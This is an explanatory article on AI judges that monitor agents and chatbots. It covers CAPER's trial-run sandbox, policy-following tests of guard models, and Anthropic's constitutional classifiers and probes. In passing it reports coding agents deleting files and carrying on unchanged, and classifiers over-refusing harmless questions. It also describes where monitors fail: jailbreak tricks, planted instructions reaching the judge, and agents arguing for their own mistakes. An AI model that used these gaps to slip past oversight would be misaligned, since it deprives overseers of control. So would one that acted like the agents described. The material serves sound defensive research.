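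This method can make verdicts more consistent by changing what the rule requires. "Respect" arguably demands more than "not infringe", and a rule that requires less is easier to agree on. Most of the seven people who reviewed the revised rules saw no substantial shift in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may still depart from what the rule's author intended. The twelve readings also came from a single model, and they may agree more than readings from different people would.

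It therefore seems safer to have people settle the hard cases. The company can give several employees the rule and a few dozen borderline calls, and ask each to judge the calls independently. Rewording the rule won't help if they disagree about the facts, such as what the ticket is about. If they disagree about what the rule means, its owner should decide and add the decision as an example. For the courier, that might be "a phone number, for a parcel out for delivery that day". Anthropic also provides a command that has a model review customers' rules and flag ambiguous ones. This is an easy first check, but it can't settle what the company meant.

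No list of decisions will cover every future case, so the rule should also include instructions for cases the list doesn't cover. In experiments by He and colleagues, models usually disagreed less when the prompt specified a way of reading the rule, although the best choice varied from rule to rule. Without such guidance, the models tended to read rules broadly, which causes false blocks when applied to a ban and lets data out when applied to an exception. For the support agent, a sensible instruction would be to read the exceptions and the list of recipients narrowly, and to disallow any type of information that the list doesn't mention.

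Some disagreements will remain because people have different views about privacy. *Say Something Else* (2026) draws on earlier research showing that people often disagree about what counts as a violation, and argues that fixed filters alone can't determine how much information an agent should reveal. When employees still disagree after discussion, the judge shouldn't give a confident verdict. The rule can tell it to refer the case to a person, provided such cases are rare enough that someone will read them properly.

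### Checking that the judge reads the rule

Careful drafting helps only if the judge's verdicts depend on the rule's text. A model that blocks anything resembling a leak can score well on an ordinary test, because most calls that look like leaks are violations under most rules. To find out whether the rule affects the verdict, a tester has to keep the action fixed and change the rule so that the correct verdict changes.

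Feng and colleagues built a dataset called AdaptiveSafety partly from such pairs, with 10,939 examples for training and 1,000 for testing. Some pairs keep the record of an agent's actions the same and change a permission, condition, threshold or exception in the policy, while others keep the policy the same and change the facts, for instance from an authorised action to an unauthorised one. They trained a family of judges called AdaGuard on these examples. The 4-billion-parameter version judged 89.30% of the AdaptiveSafety test cases correctly but missed 17.4% of the violations, which made up half of the test cases.

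AdaGuard's accuracy was only 71.82% on DynaBench, a set of rules and conversations from other researchers. Three models without AdaGuard's training did better: DynaGuard-8B scored 80.11%, GPT-5.2 83.06% and an earlier version of Jev 83.61%. Some of AdaGuard's success on its own test therefore probably comes from training on similar examples.

DynaBench is a poor test of whether a judge uses the policy. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found that a simple model could separate DynaBench's violations from its permitted cases almost perfectly using only which words appeared, without the policy. AdaGuard's 89.30% doesn't settle the question either, because it is an average over all the cases and doesn't show how often the verdict changed when only the policy changed.

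To test whether models base their verdicts on the rules they are given, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took cases that broke a rule and deleted only that rule, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The general model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained specifically to apply custom policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. Shuffling the order of the rules should make no difference, but it lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 points.

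Li and colleagues then trained their own judge, also called LPG, to tie each verdict to the clause it cites. A judge that cites the right clause may still not base its verdict on it. LPG identified the governing clause 91–95% of the time, but when Sadhu and colleagues replaced the violated clause with one that permitted the same behaviour, LPG changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

Deleting or reversing a rule has a weakness as a test, since a judge could pass by noticing whether the rule sounds permissive or strict. Sadhu and colleagues avoided this by crossing two rules with two situations. A version for the support agent might be:

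| | Send order histories to the courier | Send order histories to the marketing agency |
|---|---|---|
| The courier may see order histories and the agency may not | Allow | Block |
| The agency may see order histories and the courier may not | Block | Allow |

A judge that treats the marketing agency as suspicious under both rules gets two of the four right. Getting all four right requires combining the rule with the action, though random guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 such sets. The fast guard models they tried got at most 1% of the sets fully right. A general model with 8 billion parameters got no sets fully right when it had to answer immediately, but 74.4% of a sample of 40 when it could reason step by step (95% confidence interval 58.9% to 85.4%).

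These were small models, and the rules depended on numerical limits, which a company would be better off checking with code. Larger judges may well do better on a disclosure rule. Beno's results are mildly encouraging, since adding text to the rules moved the verdicts of strong decision models in the right direction. But Beno never changed a rule in a way that reversed the right answer, so the experiment can't rule out that a judge mostly follows its own habits rather than the rule's text.

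A company can run the test on its own judge by making a few edits to its rule. Deleting the courier's entry should change the verdict on an email giving the courier a delivery address from allowed to blocked. Adding phone numbers to that entry should let the driver's request through, and reordering the list should change nothing. If the judge fails, the company can first try letting it reason before it answers. A company that trains its own judge can also train it on pairs of original and edited rules. *SingGuard* (2026) does this by widening or narrowing rules, adding exemptions, and working out the correct label again after each change, on the grounds that putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will adapt to it.

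## Choosing what the judge sees

A judge can apply its rule correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if its input leaves out the fact that decides the case. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which runs two lists of steps from a project file called the Makefile. In one workspace, the "clean" steps delete only the build folder, which the agent can regenerate. In another, they delete the source code and the project's recorded history. The request and the command are the same in both, so a judge that sees only those can't tell which one to block.

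Makefiles are only one source of this problem. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SABER*, a benchmark of how safely coding agents act, that resetting a database is routine in development but catastrophic in production. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, one cause was a filter that checked a command's text rather than its effect. Agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports of incidents or demonstrated attacks that recorded the agent's reaction. People mostly report failures, so these figures show how failures happen but not how common they are.

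Much of what the support agent does is easier to judge, because the call contains an email's recipient and wording. But a call can also refer to things it doesn't contain, such as a folder, an attachment or a mailing list. Like the Makefile, Wu and Gong's onboarding folder has contents that the call doesn't show, in this case a misplaced pay document.

### Running the command before judging it

Wu and colleagues built a system called CAPER, released in October 2026, that gets the missing facts by trying the command out. It handles each shell command in five steps:

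1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the sandbox in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with network access turned off, and records what the command asks the operating system to do, such as opening a file or a connection. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. It condenses that record into a short report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and any reads of passwords or other protected data. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines.
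4. The judge, a language model, reads the report along with the user's task, the conversation and the command, and then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the judge allows it, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output, so the command runs only once. If the judge blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, the agent ran a project's dependency-checking script. The report showed that the script had read a credentials file and then tried to reach outside servers, which a dependency check has no reason to do. The sandbox had already stopped the connections, and the judge blocked the command. The report also lists what a process read before it tried to send anything. These reads only suggest what the process was sending, and the report includes the basis for linking them to the attempted send so that the judge can weigh it.

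The trial run adds about half a second of delay for an allowed command and one and a half seconds for a blocked one. The judge takes a median of 3.2 seconds with the report, about the same as without it.

### What the trial run changed

Wu and colleagues first tested CAPER on SABER, which gives an agent a legitimate request in a realistic project where the obvious way to fulfill it may cause harm. The harm can come from following instructions planted in a file, choosing a method carelessly, or ignoring a warning in the project. SABER scores the agent's commands and their effects on the workspace, so the agent's final message does not affect its score. Hu and colleagues found that even the best of 13 models caused harm in more than 54% of tasks.

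Wu and colleagues' agent, GLM-5.3-Flash, was much safer to begin with, causing harm in 19.7% of SABER tasks with no judge. The rate ranged from 14.8% to 21.2% across six existing safeguards and was 6.7% with CAPER. These figures use SABER scoring that Wu and colleagues corrected to remove what they considered false alarms. CAPER also had the lowest rate under the original scoring, at 9.0%.

To isolate harm that a command's text doesn't show, they also built a benchmark called YoloFS-Ext from 13 of Zhong and colleagues' projects. In each dangerous task, the user asks the agent to run a tool, for example to deploy a website. The tool does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. The harmful step is in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless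 tool, so blocking the twin's command is a false block.

With CAPER, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for the six existing systems. CAPER blocked only one of the safe twins (1.0%). A guard model called TS-Guard had the most harm, even though it blocked at least one command in 87% of all the tasks. It blocked the harmful command in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the matching command in 8.8% of the twins. Making such a judge stricter would mostly produce more false blocks.

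Claude Code's auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, and replacing its judge with CAPER cut this to 6.9%. Both judges ran on the same OpenAI model, so the result is better evidence about the judges' designs than about how Anthropic's own model would have performed.

YoloFS-Ext suits CAPER particularly well because all of its hidden harm is changes to local files, which a trial run exposes. SABER covers more kinds of harm, and CAPER's advantage there was smaller.

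### Predicted and observed effects

A cheaper way to get at a command's effects is to ask a model to predict them. Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches on YoloFS-Ext, using the same judge each time:

| What the judge read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
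| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the judge predictions prevented at least as much harm as showing it observations. The difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks, so it could be chance. But predictions did not improve results on the safe twins.

The reason seems to be that allowing a command takes different evidence from blocking it. A prediction can give the judge reason to suspect a command, but to allow the safe twin with confidence, the judge needs to know that nothing else will happen. A trial run provides good evidence of this by listing every file that changed. The predicting model could only read the command and the files it led to, up to three levels deep. It couldn't read compiled programs, and the judge blocked all 24 safe twins that used one. The judge also blocked 46% of the safe twins that used an ordinary script, even though the model could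 read the script in full.

Other research also suggests that predictions can make a system more cautious without making it more discerning. *SafePred* (2026) argues for prediction because it can reveal risks that emerge several steps later. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with four models. Blocking actions with dangerous predicted consequences improved all four models' safety scores on digital office tasks, but used about six times as many tokens. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe fell for three of the four models. The predictions were also less reliable further ahead, where they should help most according to *SafePred*.

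Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the content of the predictions and found that some of the safety gains remained. The models must have been reacting partly to the presence of a warning, whatever its content. That would explain why predictions in Wu and colleagues' test reduced harm but didn't help the judge recognise the safe twins.

A report of an action's observed effects helps only if the judge can interpret it. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model as the judge, the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report also needs to include the changed lines. Without them, CAPER's harm rate rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, and overwritten files accounted for the whole increase. A list of files makes a deletion obvious but shows an overwrite only as a change in file size.

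### Where a trial run stops working

CAPER can restore files, but it can't recall an email or undo a change to a remote database, so it turns the network off during the trial. As a result, commands that need the network can't finish their work. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing access to a few approved sites, or routing traffic to a recorder that sends back placeholder replies.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes another solution from Google DeepMind. Tether also runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, but it holds outgoing requests until they are approved. Its verdicts come from fixed rules that track sensitive data, much as FORGE's do. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file and uploads it again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, even though the two upload commands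 are identical.

On two sets of coding tasks, Tether stopped every attack within its scope, with false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. Tether can block database queries and background programs altogether, but it can't trace what happens inside them, so cases that involve them are outside its scope. This gap is serious for the support agent, because the customer records are in a database.

A trial also shows only one run, and a program may behave differently on another day, or detect that it is in a sandbox and wait. An attacker could also split the harm across several innocent-looking commands, or plant text in a file so that it reaches the judge through the report. Neither of Wu and colleagues' benchmarks included an attacker who adapted to CAPER, so their results don't show how well CAPER would resist one.

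CAPER covers only shell commands. It leaves other tools to the agent's existing controls, on the grounds that a call to edit a file, for example, already shows the change. The support agent mainly sends email and shares files. A company can't send a trial email, but its mail system could assemble the final message, open its attachments, replace a mailing list with the names on it, and hold everything in an outbox while the judge reads it. For a shared folder, code could list the files and everyone who would gain access. Both methods describe the situation before the call runs, so they avoid some of the uncertainty of a prediction.

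### How much of the conversation to include

A judge has to see the conversation to tell whether anyone asked for an action, because the action's effects don't show this. The conversation also contains the agent's explanations and the output of its tools.

Anthropic gives its Claude Code judge the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but removes everything else the agent wrote, so that the agent can't talk the judge into a bad decision. It also removes tool outputs, which is the judge's main defence against prompt injection. The judge can often do without them. If instructions on a web page lead the agent to send passwords to a stranger, the judge can tell from the user's messages alone that the user never asked for this.

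When Anthropic restored the agent's explanations and the tool outputs to the record, the judge got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to frame its decision. Removing the user's messages along with the explanations and tool outputs gave the lowest miss rate, but the judge then blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for these variants, and its test set of real overreaching actions had only 52 examples, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

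OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice for Codex, withholding only the agent's hidden reasoning from the reviewer. The reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool outputs, and this context lets it trace where a detail came from. It can also run read-only checks to find missing facts, though it rarely does. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, Anthropic's judge can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. The two products differ in too many other ways to show which choice is better.

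In Wu and colleagues' results, when the judge saw no observed effects, giving it the full conversation instead of only the command cut harm from 44.1% to 17.6% but raised false blocks from 52.0% to 61.8%. When the judge did see observed effects, it performed best without the conversation, with 1.0% of dangerous tasks ending in harm and no safe twins blocked. The conversation may have substituted for the missing evidence, since it included the contents of files the agent had opened. But YoloFS-Ext can't measure how much the conversation helps a judge assess consent, which the support agent's rule often depends on, because no user in it authorises the hidden harm.

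Google's Chrome browser isolates its judge more than Anthropic does. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a model that checks whether each action serves the user's goal. The model sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so it has less context but a simpler job. This may be enough to detect that a shopping agent has opened a banking site. It wouldn't be enough to apply a rule like "don't expose customer data" to an outgoing email, because the judge would have to read the email to know what it reveals.

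For the same reason, a company can't keep all hostile text away from the support agent's judge. The email's body is part of the call, and the agent may have copied some of it from a malicious message. CAPER's judge has instructions to treat everything it receives as evidence and never as orders, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee that it will ignore orders in the email.

### Adding facts from a trusted source

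Ordinary code can give the judge some of the missing context without giving the agent a chance to persuade it. According to Anthropic's documentation, if Claude Code runs a command to find out whether a repository is public, the judge sees the command but not the output. By August 2026, Anthropic's system was itself checking whether the destination of an upload was public, private or trusted. It also shows the judge any unsaved work before a command that could discard it. Adding such context was Anthropic's main response to synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and the judge's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

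Beno's main tests gave judges only the call and basic details such as the working directory, and Beno doesn't establish how many of the remaining errors trusted facts would correct. For the support agent, code can already supply the recipient's identity and the list of opened records. But customers' requests arrive as incoming email, so a system that removes all tool outputs would hide a customer's request for her own invoice. The company could give the judge her message, marked as untrusted, with a note from the mail system on whether it came from the address on her account.

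A similar problem arises when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instructions reach the second as if they were a user's messages, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the judge when the first agent hands over the task, while the person's actual request is still visible. It runs the judge again when the second agent returns its results, but this second check only attaches a warning.

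### Long actions

Some actions are too long for a judge to read in full. Beno tested the effect of cutting them off by giving judges only the first 16 KiB (about 16,000 characters) of longer tool calls. Recall fell by 9 to 39 percentage points for 19 of the 21 models tested. Ten models that had caught every violation in the full calls all dropped to 65.2%. The identical drop suggests that the missing text was the problem and that a better model wouldn't have helped. The test included only 20 of these longer calls, so the size of the loss is very uncertain.

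If the judge sees only the beginning of what the support agent sends, it could miss a customer's details near the bottom of a long email thread or in the later rows of a spreadsheet. Code can scan the whole spreadsheet and report how many customers it covers and which columns it contains. A judge can read a long email in parts. If some of the content still goes unread, the system should tell the judge, and the company might reasonably require a person's approval. Similarly, when a CAPER report grows too long, CAPER groups files by folder or replaces them with counts, and records how much it has omitted.

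### Before, during or after the action

A judge can assess a call before it runs, after it has finished, or in between, while the system holds its effects in a sandbox or outbox. Judging a finished call provides the most evidence but works only if someone can still undo the harm.

Zhong and colleagues tested a version of this with YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes provisional until the user accepts them. It shows the agent what each command changed so the agent can reverse its own mistakes. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the user could still have rejected the changes.

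The larger test by Wu and colleagues was less encouraging. Across their 102 dangerous tasks, the agent reversed something in 66, and only three of those ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. These figures count harm in the files as the agent would have handed them to the user, so an attentive user could have prevented some of it. But on SABER, harm was slightly more common with YoloFS than with no safeguard (21.2% against 19.7%). Wu and colleagues attribute this to leaked credentials, which no file system can recall. Leaked customer data is just as hard to recall, so the support agent's judge has to decide before the email is sent.

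Not every action needs a verdict. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that OpenAI's reviewer considers only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. In their illustration from internal use, that was 720 of 10,000 actions. They acknowledge that a model could do harm inside the sandbox without the reviewer seeing it. Anthropic lets Claude Code read files and edit a project's own files without consulting the judge, partly because developers can review those edits later. The support agent could likewise open a customer's record without a verdict, as long as the judge sees that it did so when the agent next tries to send something.

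A reasonable starting point for the support agent's judge would be the finished email with its attachments, the facts that code has looked up, and the messages from the support employee in charge. It would leave out the agent's own explanations. The table sets out the main choices:

| Input | What it reveals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The call alone | The tool, the recipient and the wording | Hides what is in linked files, folders and scripts, and whether anyone asked for the action |
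| The user's messages | What the user asked for | The judge may treat a vague request as consent |
| The agent's explanations | Why the agent chose the action | The agent can argue for its own mistake |
| Tool outputs | What the agent has read and where its details came from | Lets planted instructions reach the judge, and makes the input longer |
| Facts looked up by code | Who the recipient is, or whether a destination is public | Someone has to build each lookup in advance |
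| Predicted effects | Possible harm from actions that the system can't try out | Extra model calls, and many false blocks remain |
| Observed effects of a trial run | Actual file changes and attempted connections | Needs a sandbox that can be reset, and shows only one run |
| Effects after the action | What really happened | Comes too late for anything already sent |

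## Training a judge from written rules: constitutional classifiers

After deciding what the judge reads, a company has to choose what kind of model to use. The simplest choice is a general model with the rule in its prompt, which is how the judge in Claude Code works. The company can instead fine-tune a smaller model, which means training it further on labelled examples of this one task. It can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the agent's internal activations (the numbers the agent's model computes as it processes text). It can also combine judges in a cascade, where a judge that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more.

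Anthropic has tried all of these on the same problem, which makes them easier to compare. Its constitutional classifiers stop Claude from giving out information about chemical, biological and other weapons, and papers from 2025 and 2026 describe how they work and what they cost. The options differ roughly as follows:

| Type of judge | Cost | Speed | Changing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted general model | High, because a large model reads everything | Slowest, especially if it reasons first | Edit the prompt and retest |
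| Fine-tuned guard model | Lower, because a smaller model can do the job | Faster | Usually new examples and more training |
| Probe | Almost nothing if the agent's model is already running | Scores each word as the model processes it | New examples and more training, which is quick |
| Cascade | Mostly depends on the first stage | Fast except for the cases it passes on | Every stage may need changing |

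Most of the cost of running a judge comes from reading the exchange. In 1,000 real exchanges that Anthropic sampled, the input averaged about 19,300 tokens (words or parts of words) and the reply about 600. A judge as large as the model it guards therefore nearly doubles the total cost, even if its verdict is one word. Reasoning before the verdict added 230 to 250 tokens each time.

Prompted judges are the easiest to change. Some guard models also take the rule as part of their input, which should make retraining unnecessary. But these models can keep judging the way they learned to in training even when the rule changes, as Li and colleagues found with DynaGuard.

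### From a constitution to a trained judge

Anthropic's 2025 method starts with a constitution, which here means two lists in plain English. For the chemical-weapons classifiers, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted list includes household chemicals and high-school chemistry. It also includes requests that are harmful in other ways, such as help with ransomware or a Ponzi scheme, because these classifiers screen only for chemical weapons and other safeguards handle other harms.

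Anthropic trained classifiers with and without examples generated from the permitted list, and including them improved robustness by more than 40%. Learning what to let through also helps a judge catch violations. A judge that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid constant false alarms, and a high threshold lets more real violations through.

Next, a version of Claude without the usual training to refuse harmful requests writes requests for each category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. This produces labelled examples without collecting real weapons requests, and developers can generate a new set when the constitution changes.

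Anthropic then varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the instructions around them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It also adds ordinary harmless conversations. More data and more kinds of variation generally helped, but quality also mattered. Anthropic left out one set of automatically generated attacks because its supposedly harmless examples were so close to the forbidden categories that they interfered with training.

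The first system had two classifiers. One checked the user's input, and the other checked Claude's reply as Claude wrote it, updating its score after every token so that the system could stop a harmful reply partway through. Both were built from Claude 3.5 Haiku as it was before Anthropic trained it to be a helpful and harmless assistant. Starting from the finished assistant gave worse results, probably because that training had already shaped what it treated as harmful. For instance, it might treat any discussion of explosives as harmful when the constitution covers only chemical weapons. Any model used as a judge has the same problem if it follows its habits instead of the rule it was given.

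The last step is to set the score thresholds for blocking. Anthropic first set limits on false positives, then chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the classifiers could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. The limit was 5% for single questions and for a benchmark of requests that models tend to refuse unnecessarily.

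### What the first version achieved

In automated tests with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant.

Anthropic also compared the classifiers with three versions of a prompted judge: one with instructions only, one that reasoned first and one with 32 examples in its prompt. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than Haiku, yet the fine-tuned classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, added fewer refusals and cost less. General models have improved a lot in the nearly two years since these results, so the accuracy advantage may have shrunk. The cost advantage should last longer, because small models are cheaper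 to run than large ones.

Refusal rates vary widely between users, which the average doesn't show. In a sample of 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are much more technical. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. A support company could similarly see very few false blocks overall but many in its accounts team, which routinely sends billing records.

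### Reading the exchange as a whole

Attackers found a weakness in judging the input and the reply separately, because each can look less harmful alone than the whole exchange does. For example, they could get Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that its reply looked harmless when judged without the input. They could also scatter a forbidden question through computer code and ask Claude to reassemble and answer it.

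Constitutional Classifiers++, the successor Anthropic published in January 2026, therefore uses an exchange classifier. It checks the user's input first, then reads the reply in light of that input as Claude writes it. It needed no new training technique because the existing input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges. In human red-teaming, it had about half as many serious failures per attempt as the older design, but it cost 50% more to run.

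### Making it cheap

To reduce compute, Anthropic first used a cascade of two text classifiers. The first classifier, about a third the size of the second, screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to the second. Only the second could trigger a refusal, so the first could flag many harmless exchanges without itself blocking them.

If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, screening everything with the smaller one uses about 0.33 units, and sending a tenth of the traffic to the larger one adds 0.10. The total is 0.43 units instead of 1, and screening accounts for 77% of it. Anthropic reports that the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, although a newer model and more efficient software account for much of that reduction.

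Since the screen now used the most compute, the next step was to replace it with a probe, which needs very little extra compute because it reuses activations that Claude already computes to write its reply. By Anthropic's estimate, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. In the final system, the probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so by the same arithmetic the compute figure falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which agrees with the eightfold reduction Anthropic reports.

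The second stage of a cascade can't catch violations that the first stage doesn't pass on. If 100 of the support agent's 10,000 monthly calls are violations and the screen passes on 98 of them, even a perfect second judge would leave a miss rate of 2%. For this reason, Anthropic set the threshold of its first text classifier low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks it had collected from internal red-teaming.

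### How the probe learns

The probe is very simple. At each token, it multiplies the activations from every layer of Claude by a set of learned weights and adds them up. A positive total suggests harm and a negative one suggests the opposite. It then averages the totals over the last M tokens:

```
z(t) = w · a(t) + b
s(t) = [ z(t) + z(t−1) + ... + z(t−M+1) ] / M
```

Here a(t) stands for the activations at token t, w and b are the probe's learned parameters, and s(t) is the smoothed score. Anthropic found that M = 16 worked best. Averaging prevents one odd token from causing a whole reply to be flagged. If fifteen tokens score −3 and one scores +10, the average is about −2.2, which still counts as harmless. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

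Training is harder, because each label applies to a whole exchange and the probe has to give a score at every token. Imagine two emails that open with the same polite paragraph, after which only one goes on to describe a customer's illness. Ordinary training would label the opening as harmful in one email and harmless in the other, so the probe would settle on a probability of 50% for a paragraph that is perfectly innocent. Anthropic's solution is to give some tokens more weight than others:

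```
weight(t) = exp( s(t)/τ ) / Σ exp( s(u)/τ )
loss      = Σ weight(t) · L( y, σ(s(t)) )
```

The first sum runs over every scored token u in the exchange, and the second over every scored token t. The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, σ converts the score into a probability, and L is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for predictions far from the label. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the total loss. The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Anthropic used τ = 1, which gives a token that scores +4 about 3,000 times the weight of one that scores −4.

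The probe can therefore treat the polite opening as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score once the illness comes up. A high score anywhere in a harmless email carries a heavy penalty, which suits a system where a single flag ends the reply. In Anthropic's tests, smoothing and weighting each made the probe better at catching attacks, and using both worked best. The probe did worse when it read fewer of Claude's layers.

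On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, the finished probe did better than the small text classifier and almost as well as the larger one. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason to use it as a screen and not let it refuse requests by itself.

### Why the two judges work well together

When the probe passes on an exchange, the system doesn't simply defer to the text classifier. It combines their scores:

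```
final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score
```

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is +0.65, and the system refuses only if that exceeds its threshold. A strong enough score from either judge can outweigh the other's.

Two judges are most useful together when they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 10 of the 100 violations in a month. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same violation only about once. If they always miss the same ones, the second judge catches no additional violations. Two text classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to be closer to the second case, because wording that fools one will often fool the other. The probe learned from similar examples, but it reads Claude's activations instead of the text.

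Anthropic checked this by comparing how the judges ranked the same jailbreak attempts from least to most harmful. The probe and the larger text classifier agreed less on the ranking than the two text classifiers did. This is only indirect evidence about mistakes, since two judges can rank cases differently even when both get them right. The results of combining judges are better evidence. Together, the probe and the larger text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and they outperformed the two text classifiers combined, which use more compute.

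Anthropic chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks it then tested them on, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. The effect is probably small for the pair of the probe and the larger classifier, because equal weights did almost as well. A bigger uncertainty is that the attacks were recorded, and none of the attackers had been trying to fool this particular pair.

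### Reading the refusal figures

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system as a shadow deployment, scoring real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on the results. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, reports that the system adds about 1% to computation and describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries".

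That description is not quite right, because the paper defines the 0.05% as a share of all queries. It is a flag rate, and it includes any real attempts to get weapons information. To turn it into a false-block rate, someone would have to read the flagged queries and count how many were harmless. Still, even if every flag was a mistake, the false-block rate can't be much above 0.05%, because nearly all of Claude's traffic is presumably permitted. The flag rate is less useful as a ceiling where violations are more common. In the support agent's invented month, the flag rate was almost 2% and the false-block rate was half that.

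Like any flag rate, the 0.05% doesn't show what share of the flags were mistakes or how many violations the system missed.

Comparisons with the older system need similar care. The 2025 paper gives its cost in refusals as 0.38 percentage points, but the 2026 paper's comparison of four systems gives 0.073% for the older design:

| System | Computing cost compared with the older design | Share of real traffic refused |
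|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The two figures describe different systems. For the 2026 comparison, Anthropic rebuilt the older design with a constitution that covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical ones. It set the rebuilt system's thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The 2025 limits allowed up to 0.5 points of added false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations. The 0.073% is a share of live traffic in the first week of deployment, while the 0.38 points came from the sample of 5,000 conversations. It is unclear how much each difference contributed, but the stricter limit on refusals could explain much of the gap.

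Anthropic's headline result is an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt version, the drop is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more often than the two intermediate ones, so its main advantage is that it uses about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier.

### Broader rules later in 2026

The 0.05% applied to a narrow rule about weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a much more capable model in June, with classifiers that covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. On average, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That limit can't be compared directly with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries and the rule was far broader. Anthropic had also set the classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless,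 as a "safety margin" against missing harmful ones. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the safeguards.

When a request was flagged, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it, so the user was not refused. A false alarm therefore does less harm than a refusal would, but it still does some. On the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on those where its safeguards diverted responses to the weaker model. Some of that gap could come from differences between the tasks.

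In June, someone reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier in less than three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

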